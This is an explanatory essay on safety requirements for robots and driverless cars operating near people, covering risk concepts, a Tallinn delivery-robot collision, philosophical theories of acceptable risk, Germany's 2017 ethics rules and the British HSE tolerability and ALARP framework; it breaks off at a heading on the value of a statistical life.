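# Human safety as a requirement for AI systems that operate near people, and how acceptable risk is set

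## What it means for a machine to be safe around people

Driverless cars, warehouse robots, delivery robots on pavements and robot arms that share a bench with a worker all operate close to people and can injure or kill them. Human safety, as a requirement, means that the makers and operators of such machines must keep this danger within a limit that society accepts. Engineers met versions of this requirement for lifts, presses and railway signals long before computers. They now have to meet it for machines whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, and which often work in surroundings that nobody controls, such as a street.

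A delivery robot is a simple example. It is a small box on wheels that carries food or parcels along the pavement, among pedestrians, and crosses roads on the way. Starship Technologies runs 2,700 of them. Together they cross roads 100,000 times a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*.

At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The driver of an approaching city bus braked hard but still hit the robot. Standing passengers fell, and Daily Baltic reported up to nine injuries, all inside the bus, in *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

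### From hazard to harm

Harm here means injury to a person or damage to a person's health, including death. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards bodies use to keep their safety vocabulary consistent, also counts damage to property and the environment. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) describes robots shattering glass panels in crashes where nobody reported an injury. That damage is harm under the guide's definition but not under the one used here.

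A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a loaded robot rolling along a pavement or a robot standing still on a dark footpath, where somebody may trip over it. Hazards can exist for years without hurting anyone. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hazard leads to harm. The hazard stays latent until the machine behaves dangerously, such as by failing to slow down, while a person is close by. That combination is a hazardous event, and harm follows if nobody brings it under control.

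Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Nolte and colleagues break the likelihood into how often the machine behaves dangerously, how much of its time it spends where people could come to harm (the exposure), and how often somebody can still control the event. Some invented numbers show how these work together. Suppose that a robot wrongly enters the road once in a million crossings, that a vehicle is close enough to matter in one of ten such cases, and that in one of five of those nobody manages to prevent an injury. The chance of an injury at any one crossing is then

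1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50,000,000.

If a robot injures someone about once in every 50 million street crossings, the risk to a pedestrian crossing beside it is negligible. But a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day would still injure somebody about every 500 days.

The severity of a collision depends largely on the robot's weight and speed. Crash tests described in the Canadian magazine Policy Options showed that a 60-kilogram robot travelling at 11 km/h can cause severe injuries, especially to children, who are more likely to be hit in the head or torso. Most pavement robots weigh no more than 45 kilograms. Kinetic energy grows in proportion to weight but with the square of speed, so the 60-kilogram robot carries about 280 joules at 11 km/h and only 70 at half that speed. Halving a robot's speed therefore reduces the severity of a collision more than halving its weight.

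The Tallinn collision complicates this picture slightly, because the driver braked to control one hazardous event and the braking threw the passengers to the floor. An analyst who listed only what a small robot might hit would have left out the passengers, who were the people hurt.

Designers add protective measures, such as a low top speed, a flag or flashing light, and sensors that stop the wheels when somebody steps in front. The risk that remains is the residual risk. Many measures work by bringing the machine to a safe state, a condition it can enter after a fault and in which it poses no unreasonable risk. Stopping is usually enough on a pavement, but it may not be in the middle of a road. One robot froze halfway across a Tallinn street while the traffic waited, as Such TV reported in *Move, slowpoke! Estonian delivery robot gets a KICK from pedestrian at crosswalk*. After the October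 collision, the transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene. Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and waiting there for several minutes, according to the incident register The Machine Record in *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

Starship also routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This narrowed their operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. Avoiding a junction is a crude measure, but it removes all exposure there.

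### Two meanings of "safe"

People who ask whether the robot on their street is safe probably want to know whether it can hurt them. In this absolute sense, "safe" means free of all risk. Nolte and colleagues find the same sense in the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines safety as a state of being "not in danger or at risk". An engineer who calls the robot safe claims only that its residual risk is low enough to accept.

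Engineering standards use the second, relative sense. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) collects their definitions. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The two main automotive standards, ISO 26262 for electronic faults and ISO 21448 for dangers that arise without any fault, define it as "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO/IEC guidance already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" in 1986, so the definition was not loosened to accommodate artificial intelligence.

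Unreasonable risk is risk that society's current moral standards make unacceptable in the given context. Guide 51 likewise ties the tolerable level to "the current values of society". Measurements of the robot cannot determine what society accepts, and turning those values into numerical limits requires separate principles. Braun and colleagues caution that the public may still reject a machine that meets its risk limit.

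Vehicle law mostly defines safety as engineers do. United Nations Regulation No. 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, under which authorities approve automated vehicles, require freedom from unreasonable risk, and they define a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". Germany's implementing regulation is less consistent, because one paragraph forbids automated vehicles to endanger life and limb at all, while another allows danger up to the level typical of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues point out that the first paragraph, taken literally, prohibits the vehicles altogether.

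A delivery robot poses no risk to pedestrians only if it stays in the depot, and one that halts whenever harm is conceivable will deliver very little and block the pavement. Developers cannot foresee everything that happens on a street, so some risk always remains. But when a company announces that its robots are safe, many people take "safe" to mean free of all risk. The company and the public can agree that robots must be safe and discover only after an accident that they meant different things.

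### Reliability, security and good advice

Reliability is the consistency with which a machine does what its specification demands. A machine can be reliable without being safe, and the reverse is also true. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) that a deployment error made several of the company Coco's robots change route at the same moment and jam a pavement. Coco apologised for the inconvenience, and the report mentioned no injuries, so the robots seem to have been unreliable but harmless.

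A 60-kilogram robot that travelled along the pavement outside a primary school every morning at exactly its specified 11 km/h would be perfectly reliable, but dangerous because the specification is wrong. ISO 21448 calls this specification insufficiency. It also covers performance insufficiency, where the machine lacks the technical ability to cope with the conditions it is meant for. The Tallinn robot seems to belong in the second category. Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It mentioned no broken part, so presumably nothing needed repair.

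Security is protection against people who intend damage, for instance somebody who takes over the robot through its network connection. An attack of this kind can end in physical harm, and Braun and colleagues argue that safety engineers must therefore take malicious action into account. The analysis is different, however, since an attacker looks for the weak spot and a badly placed advertisement does not. (German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, which does not help.)

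Physical safety concerns harm that a machine does through its own movement and force. The quality of a system's advice is a separate matter. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine may contribute to a death, but a person has to act on the recommendation first. When a robot's software makes a wrong choice, the robot can carry it out without anyone else acting. Researchers also study physical safety together with related subjects. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies across physical safety, cybersecurity, standards and ethics, and found that most of the work concerned physical safety.

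### Who is at risk

The people near a robot differ in what they have agreed to and what they get out of it. A user who orders lunch by delivery robot accepts the company's terms, receives the lunch and is near the robot for perhaps a minute. The user could have cooked instead. Workers who load or repair the robots spend far longer beside them. They have a wage, usually some training, and an employer with a duty to protect them, but their consent counts for less if they would lose their job by refusing.

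Bystanders have not agreed to take on any risk from a robot. The bus passengers in Tallinn were bystanders, and so was a cyclist in Jersey City who suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury in a collision, as News 12 reported in *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026). People at work can also be bystanders. A parking attendant at Arizona State University is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 in the garage where she worked, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). According to the police report, which 404 Media obtained for *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian company offered promo codes to apologize*, the robot drove off and then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. The company offered her its insurance details and some promo codes.

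GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* quotes the head of Serve Robotics, another delivery company, who argues that bystanders benefit because every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make". If that is right, the city as a whole may well become safer. But some of those trips would otherwise have been made by bicycle couriers or by people walking to the shop, and pedestrians who benefit from fewer cars also face a new hazard on the pavement. Any consent on bystanders' behalf comes from public authorities. Chicago's pilot programme, for example, ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

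Bystanders also help prevent collisions. Observers for the study *Robots Among Us* noticed that the robots' movements generally confused people, who tended to walk around the robots or change direction to avoid a collision. A low collision rate therefore depends partly on pedestrians, and it may not hold in places with many small children or blind people, who are less able to step aside.

### Where learning comes in

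The robot's software has roughly three jobs, which it repeats many times a second. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian two metres ahead and a red signal. Prediction estimates what happens next, for instance that the pedestrian will keep walking and a bus will reach the crossing in three seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. For any of these jobs, engineers can write rules or use a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Starship trains its models on records of about 200 million crossings.

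Each job can go wrong separately. The robot may predict that a child will keep walking when the child instead turns back for a dropped glove. Or it may see and predict correctly but plan a path through a gap that is too narrow. In Tallinn, according to Starship, the error was in perception. The software misread the signal as green, and the planner responded correctly to that reading. The robot rolled into the road, the driver of a nearby bus braked, and standing passengers fell over. If the road had been empty, the same misreading would have harmed nobody and probably gone unnoticed. A separate check for approaching vehicles that could overrule the signal reading might have kept the robot at the kerb.

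If a robot learns to misread signals beside bright advertisements, engineers can't fix the fault by finding and deleting a rule, because none of them wrote one. This is one reason learned components are hard to vouch for.

*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Starship's head of operations as saying afterwards that "exceptional situations do occur". They do with any machine that has residual risk. The accident raises the questions of what a company owes to bus passengers who never ordered anything from it, how much risk its robots may bring to a city, and how anyone could know, before people are injured, that the robots stay below that limit.

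## Whether the duty not to endanger life is absolute

One answer to the question of what Starship owed the bus passengers in Tallinn is that it should not have put them at any risk at all. The argument for this answer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to endanger a person's life.
2. Every powered machine that operates near people has some chance of killing one of them.
3. Therefore it is wrong to operate any powered machine near people.

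If endangering life is always wrong, and every machine that operates near people endangers life, then operating any such machine is wrong. Many people would accept each premise on its own, but almost nobody accepts the conclusion, which forbids lifts and ambulances as well as delivery robots. The premise about machines is hard to fault, because some risk remains after every protective measure. The problem is probably the word "endanger". In ordinary speech, endangering a life means creating a serious chance of death, which many machines don't do. The argument works only if "endanger" covers every chance of death, however small, and in that sense it is much less obvious that endangering people is always wrong.

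### Asimov's First Law

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the strict rule its best-known form in *Runaround* (1942). His First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. It takes priority over the Second Law, which requires obedience, and the Third, which requires self-preservation.

Asimov went on to look for the law's weaknesses. In "Little Lost Robot", a story in *I, Robot* (1950), physicists at a research base in space sometimes have to stand briefly in weak gamma radiation, which does them no harm. The robots rush in to drag them out, reasoning that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget the time and stay for an hour. Ordering the robots to keep away doesn't work, because they rank obedience below human safety.

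The base therefore obtains robots without the clause on inaction, so the robots may not harm anyone but need not rescue anyone. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go would then not count as harming him. But once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it and let it hit him.

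The robots at the base treat a remote chance of harm as if it were harm, and the strict argument is so severe because it does the same. The clause on inaction creates a further difficulty. Suppose driverless cars would prevent more deaths than they cause. The full First Law forbids a company to operate them, because they will eventually kill somebody, but also forbids it to keep them off the road, because people would die whom it could have saved. Without the clause, the company may keep the cars off the road even if they would save thousands.

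A defender of the strict argument can reply that killing is worse than failing to save, so the duty not to endanger people overrides the duty to save them whenever the two conflict. This removes the contradiction, but the duty still forbids far too much. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that people may drive in a town even though this slightly raises every resident's chance of a violent death. A right that ruled out all such risks would make society impossible. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, likewise finds that a right against all risk seems plausible at first but has implausible consequences.

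Forbidding only those risks to which people have not consented does not help much, because each resident could then veto every driver, and the drivers could veto the residents' coal fires. Ignoring chances of death below a cut-off, such as one in a million, seems more promising, but Hansson finds no basis for such a number in the theory of rights. He takes up an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick that the traditional view of rights treats stealing even a pin as a violation of the owner's rights, so it has no cut-off for small harms and no obvious source of one for small probabilities. Hansson reaches this conclusion even though he grants that a small chance of a great harm differs from a small harm.

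### Adding up lives

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, they usually multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A machine may then operate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. On this view, the duty not to endanger life is not absolute, because the risk of death is one of the harms weighed against the benefits.

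Choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths is hard to improve on when there are many similar events. Hansson imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones. Chance largely evens out over so many accidents, so the compulsory rule will save about 100 people a year. With rare events, someone who chooses only once between a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people (0.05 expected deaths) and a 0.1 chance of killing one person (0.1 expected deaths) cannot know which option will kill fewer. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by applying the same criterion to every decision about vehicle safety, since chance then evens out over the whole set.

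Hansson's main objection concerns fairness, and he illustrates it with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion, or they can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

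A consequentialist can reply that the ten neighbours who would probably die are individuals too, and that we sympathise with the repairman because we know who he is. Hansson observes that societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing an equal number of anonymous deaths, and that this preference is not easy to defend. The reply is fairly convincing when there are lives on both sides, but less so in another of his examples, a polluting factory whose neighbours bear the whole health risk while the country as a whole gets most of the profit. A consequentialist who adds up all the benefits and harms would find the factory acceptable if it earned enough, regardless of who fell ill.

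### A right that can give way

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that a factory's neighbours, like everyone else, have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He avoids the conclusion that imposing such risks is always wrong by denying that rights are absolute. If you are on holiday and I need a little of your medicine to survive, I may take it, although it is yours. I then owe you compensation, which is evidence that your right still counted when I overrode it.

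On this view, whether someone may infringe a right depends on the good that results and on the burden on the person who holds the right. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 0.01 chance of a 100-unit harm, a 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm and a certain 1-unit harm are therefore equal burdens. An ordinary car journey imposes so small a burden on each passer-by that the driver's convenience is enough to justify it. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital, and some risks are impermissible however much good would result.

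McCarthy distinguishes his view from a consequentialist sum by requiring that the good outweigh the burden by a wide margin, and perhaps also that at least one person gain more than the right-holder loses. Many tiny conveniences could not then justify imposing a grave risk on someone. He also takes intentions into account. A Sunday drive that gives a man who lives by the road a one-in-a-million chance of death seems permissible, but a game of Russian roulette on the same man at the same odds does not, even if the player enjoys it as much as the driver enjoys the drive. McCarthy's theory explains why a company that is permitted to run a dangerous machine still owes something to the people it injures. But he admits that he cannot say how much good is enough, so an engineer cannot use the theory to decide how much risk is acceptable.

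### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson also begins with a right against risk, and asks when other people may override it. He reaches his answer by correcting simpler rules. If a greater benefit to anyone were enough, the polluting factory would be allowed. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, almost all traffic would have to stop, since she gains nothing from strangers' car journeys. But she does benefit from an arrangement that lets everyone drive, including her. The benefits need not be of the same kind. For example, someone may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, and use the product of another factory whose neighbours buy from the first.

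This would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a condition of justice. Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A resident who never orders from a delivery robot may have to put up with its risk, provided she gets her fair share of the benefits of such machines in general.

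The weak point is the word "system". If it is defined broadly enough, almost any single risk passes, because everybody benefits from something in the system, such as vaccines or electricity. The condition of justice limits this. Hansson also requires the risk-taker to justify exposing this particular person to the risk, rather than just accepting the risk in general, and a benefit to the city as a whole is not enough by itself. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, though, and two people who disagree about what is equitable will get different results from it.

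### Justifying a risk to each person

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an action is right depends only on whether it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this rules out adding up small complaints to outweigh a large one, so we should save one woman from a fatal illness before we spare any number of people a mild headache. But the theory needs a further rule for risks, because a person's complaint may be about the chance of harm beforehand (the ex ante view) or about the harm that actually results (the ex post view).

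Frick (2015) illustrates the difference with an example in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. On the ex post view, we must choose the paralysing vaccine, because the complaint of even one child who would die is stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg.

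Frick defends the ex ante view, on which each child's complaint against the riskier vaccine is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Rüger counts full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, which makes the riskier vaccine worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child and the other vaccine worth 8. A parent who thought only of their own child would choose the riskier vaccine. If every parent would choose the same, we can say to each child, even one who later dies, that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

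Rüger objects to the ex ante view with a thought experiment about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain lets us choose between two targets. One is the only box made of ordinary glass, where the shot will kill the person inside. The other is the 25 boxes of thick glass, where flying splinters will disfigure the occupants and reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we must spare that person. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and not even the hostages know who is where, so each has a 1/26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected value is then 25/26 × 10 = 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, but only 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so the ex ante view recommends the killing. Rüger does not see how making the glass opaque could make the killing right.

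A defender of Frick's view can accept the result because every hostage would choose it. The worry becomes practical when a company could find out whom its machine endangers. If its cars regularly fail to recognise people in wheelchairs and nobody has checked, every pedestrian appears to have the same prospects. Frick discusses a vaccine that will fail for certain children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He permits its use because there are justifiable limits to what we must spend on identifying them. A company that skipped a cheap test could presumably not appeal to those limits.

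The ex post view avoids the glass boxes problem but has trouble allowing ordinary activities. If somebody is bound to die from an activity that many people pursue, that person's complaint seems to outweigh everyone else's convenience, which brings us close to the strict argument again. Rüger suggests that ex post contractualists consider how likely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes weighing both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* develops a form of discounting from the idea that people who certainly exist have priority over victims who may never exist. These proposals help with small risks. But when an activity is so common that a death is practically certain, discounting changes little, and the dead person's complaint has to compete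 with equally serious complaints on the other side.

### Ten saved and two killed

Driverless cars often do raise such complaints on the other side. Suppose that human drivers kill 20 people a year in a city of a million. Replacing them with a driverless fleet would save ten of the 20 but kill two people who would otherwise have lived, so total deaths would fall to 12. The risk of those two deaths might be spread evenly over the population, or it might fall entirely on 10,000 night-shift workers who walk home along unlit roads, where the cars' software is bad at recognising people. The table gives the expected figures, assuming that everyone shares equally in the ten lives saved.

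| | No fleet | Fleet, new deaths spread evenly | Fleet, new deaths among night workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Yearly risk to a night worker | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Yearly risk to anyone else | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The strict argument rules out the fleet however the deaths are distributed, and it also rules out the human drivers. Consequentialists approve of the fleet in both versions because 12 deaths are fewer than 20. They would look for improvements, such as keeping the cars off unlit roads, but if there were none they would still deploy the fleet.

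If the new deaths are spread evenly, the other views agree with the consequentialists. The fleet exposes each resident to a new two-in-a-million risk of death but removes a ten-in-a-million risk. On McCarthy's theory, that is enough to permit the infringement, and the company will probably owe compensation to the families of the two who die. Hansson's rule also permits the fleet, provided that the wider system is fair. On Frick's ex ante view, the city ought to introduce it because everyone's prospects improve. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims should receive compensation. On that view, everyone's complaint was settled beforehand, so it is unclear what the families could still claim.

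The views diverge when the night workers bear the new deaths. Each worker's yearly risk rises by 190 in a million, while everyone else's falls by ten in a million. Frick's ex ante view compares individuals, and the workers have by far the strongest complaint, so the city should reject the fleet even though eight more people will die each year without it. McCarthy's theory gives the same result if it requires somebody to gain more than a worker loses, with gains and losses measured as changes in the chance of death. If a large enough total gain is sufficient, the theory may permit the fleet. Under Hansson's rule, the workers can object that they bear the danger while others get the safety. The city could address this objection by adding street lighting or banning the fleet from those roads at night, which would be better than giving up the fleet.

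The ex post view supports the consequentialists' conclusion. Anyone the fleet kills has the strongest possible complaint, but so does each of the ten people who would die without it. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints, though Rüger notes that other philosophers dispute Scanlon's argument for this. The figures are only expected values, but if the deaths occur independently, the fleet will save more people than it kills in about 99 years out of 100. On this view, it doesn't matter that the people killed are night workers, because their deaths are no worse than anyone else's.

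Refusing the fleet for the workers' sake sacrifices a lot for fairness, and Frick concedes as much about a similar case. If we could either rescue one trapped miner or reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3 to 1 percent, he would rescue the trapped miner, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 others, it would save 20, and Frick thinks that contractualism then goes too far and must be supplemented with principles about overall well-being. Rüger finds this arbitrary. Still, Frick's concession suggests that numbers matter to almost everyone once they are large enough.

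The newspaper would name the two victims and print their pictures, but nobody could say which ten residents the fleet had saved. A city that reacted only to identifiable deaths would probably withdraw the cars, and eight more people would then die each year without anyone linking their deaths to the withdrawal.

### The German rules of 2017

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to settle these questions for real roads. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop, and the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. In August 2017, the transport ministry announced that it would implement and enforce them, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017).

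The commission rejected the strict argument. Authorities may license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition now usually called a positive risk balance. If they meet it, technically unavoidable residual risk is no reason to keep them off the road. Introducing them may even be morally required if they would prevent enough harm, although the commission was wary of forcing anyone to use them. The same rule that demands a positive balance also gives the protection of individuals priority over all "utilitarian considerations", so a positive balance is necessary but not always enough.

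When a collision is unavoidable, the software must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission recognized that property damage can also harm people, for example when a damaged road tanker spills its oil or a city's power grid collapses. It kept the rule because current technology can apply it and it gives the right answer in most cases.

The commission also prohibited any distinction between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Software may not swerve towards an old man to spare a young one. It also may not offset victims against one another, and people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. This position draws on a 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others because this would turn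 them into mere instruments.

Still, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission explains that a programmer does not yet know who the victims will be. If the software reduces every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of those it later kills, much as compulsory vaccination is in the interest of the few whom the vaccine harms. This is very close to Frick's reasoning and has the same limits. A fleet meets the condition if its new deaths are spread evenly, but not if it lowers most people's risk while raising that of night workers. The commission states the condition for crash programming and not for licensing, so its rules may still allow a fleet that endangers night workers on the road. But the commission also tells designers to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and pedestrians on unlit roads surely belong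 to that group.

The commission holds that a killing by an automated vehicle is always a wrong, even if the manufacturer did everything that could reasonably be expected of it. In that case the manufacturer is not liable, just as it is not liable for a death from a faulty airbag if it took all reasonable precautions. The victim can therefore have a valid complaint even when the company is not to blame. The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, and they recommended further study.

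### Unfairness in ordinary driving

A vehicle rarely has to choose between victims, although much of the literature debates such crash dilemmas. The commission thought that designers should prevent these dilemmas by making vehicles drive defensively, and that no general rule could settle them beyond dispute. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving (2026)* reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that everyday decisions about braking, following distance and passing cyclists matter more, because they constantly distribute risk among road users.

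Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can pass a cyclist closely, at a risk of one unit to its passenger and six to the cyclist. It can also give the cyclist more room by moving towards oncoming traffic, at a risk of four units to each of them. Passing closely has the lower total risk, seven units against eight, and is safer for the passenger, but the cyclist bears six of the seven units. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics (2026)* criticises most planning methods for considering only the risk as seen from the automated vehicle, or for assuming that everyone involved faces the same risk.

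Engineers can write the disagreement between the moral theories into the software. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving (2025)*, the cost function that the vehicle learns to minimise includes the average risk to everyone in traffic, which favours passing closely, and a penalty for large differences between individual risks, which favours giving the cyclist more room. Someone has to decide how much each part counts, and can give extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists. A car that passes thousands of cyclists a day applies that weighting each time, although no single pass is very dangerous.

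van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that even a low risk can be unfair if workers or vulnerable users carry all of it. Their subject is robots that go on learning after they leave the factory, and they compare them with a playground. Most falls there may be harmless, but parents would still want to know which children get hurt and whether the builder could reasonably have prevented it. The same questions apply to a robot's residual risk, along with who had the power to accept the risk and who can obtain protection or redress. That customers or even a majority accept the machine does not settle the matter, since the people at risk may lack information or have no realistic alternative.

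van Lier and colleagues accept a residual risk only if three conditions hold. There must be credible limits to the harm, a public justification for tolerating what remains, and a way to revise the judgment later. Playground equipment that was once safe now sometimes burns children in hotter summers, and a robot's surroundings may change just as unexpectedly. The limits must take account of how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible. A frequent fault with small, repairable effects may therefore be more acceptable than a very rare one that kills. The paper does not say how rare a fatal fault would have to be.

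## How societies decide which risks are tolerable

Long before anyone built a delivery robot, regulators had to say how rare a fatal fault must be. In Britain, the question arose over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the public get a proper account of nuclear risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, responded in 1988 with a document comparing these risks with others.

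HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which followed in 2001, distinguishes three kinds of criterion. An equity-based criterion limits the risk anyone can be made to bear, however much others gain, which is close to a right against risk. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a protective measure with the harm it prevents, which is a consequentialist approach. A technology-based criterion requires the best protection available.

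HSE combines the three criteria because each gives odd results alone. Regulators who rely on an equity-based limit tend to assume the worst case and overestimate the risk. A utility-based criterion sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A technology-based criterion, applied consistently, would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories.

### The three British regions

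HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so small that HSE usually asks for nothing more. The tolerable region lies between these two and covers risks that people put up with for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience. They still expect somebody to assess these risks properly, review them periodically and keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

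The unacceptable region begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who are exposed for the sake of society as a whole. The broadly acceptable region lies below 1 in a million a year for both groups.

The limit for workers comes from HSE's work on nuclear power, where HSE thought that 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any large group of workers could just tolerate for much of their working lives. HSE simply divided this by ten to set the limit for the public. It justifies the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with a person's overall risk of dying in any one year, which is about 1 in 100 when averaged over a lifetime. An extra one in a million increases that risk by one part in 10,000.

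HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry. HSE also calls the numbers guidelines, to be read with common sense. In 2025, HSE was reviewing its advice to inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

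HSE is much stricter about some new risks. It advises planning authorities against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than altering an existing plant or estate. The same reasoning supports a strict limit for delivery robots in cities that do not have them yet.

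### As low as reasonably practicable

A company that stays below the upper limit still has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

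The test therefore favours safety. ALARP requires a company to adopt a measure even if the costs somewhat exceed the benefits, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two clear examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

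For harder cases, the courts have not said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors started from a rule of thumb, which HSE traces to the Sizewell B inquiry. Where workers were at risk, costs could be up to three times the benefits before the disproportion counted as gross. For the public, the factor was two if the risk was low and ten if it was high.

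HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant with a lifetime of 25 years. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values each prevented death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, so preventing the deaths is worth

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684.

The injuries bring the total to £9,283. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the danger. The disaster would kill 20 people, but the sum is this low because the chance that it ever happens at this plant is only 1 in 4,000.

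Such a calculation cannot justify a risk in the unacceptable region, and a company cannot use it to avoid established good practice. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if it runs only briefly. Inspectors settle most cases by checking for good practice, without estimating the risk.

This is harder with a new technology because there may be no good practice to compare it with. A precaution does not become good practice just because one company adopts it. If one manufacturer fitted its delivery robots with a second sensor for approaching traffic, HSE would not expect other manufacturers to do the same until it had recognised the sensor as good practice. Before then, each company would have to compare the sensor's cost with the risk it removes.

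### The value of a statistical life

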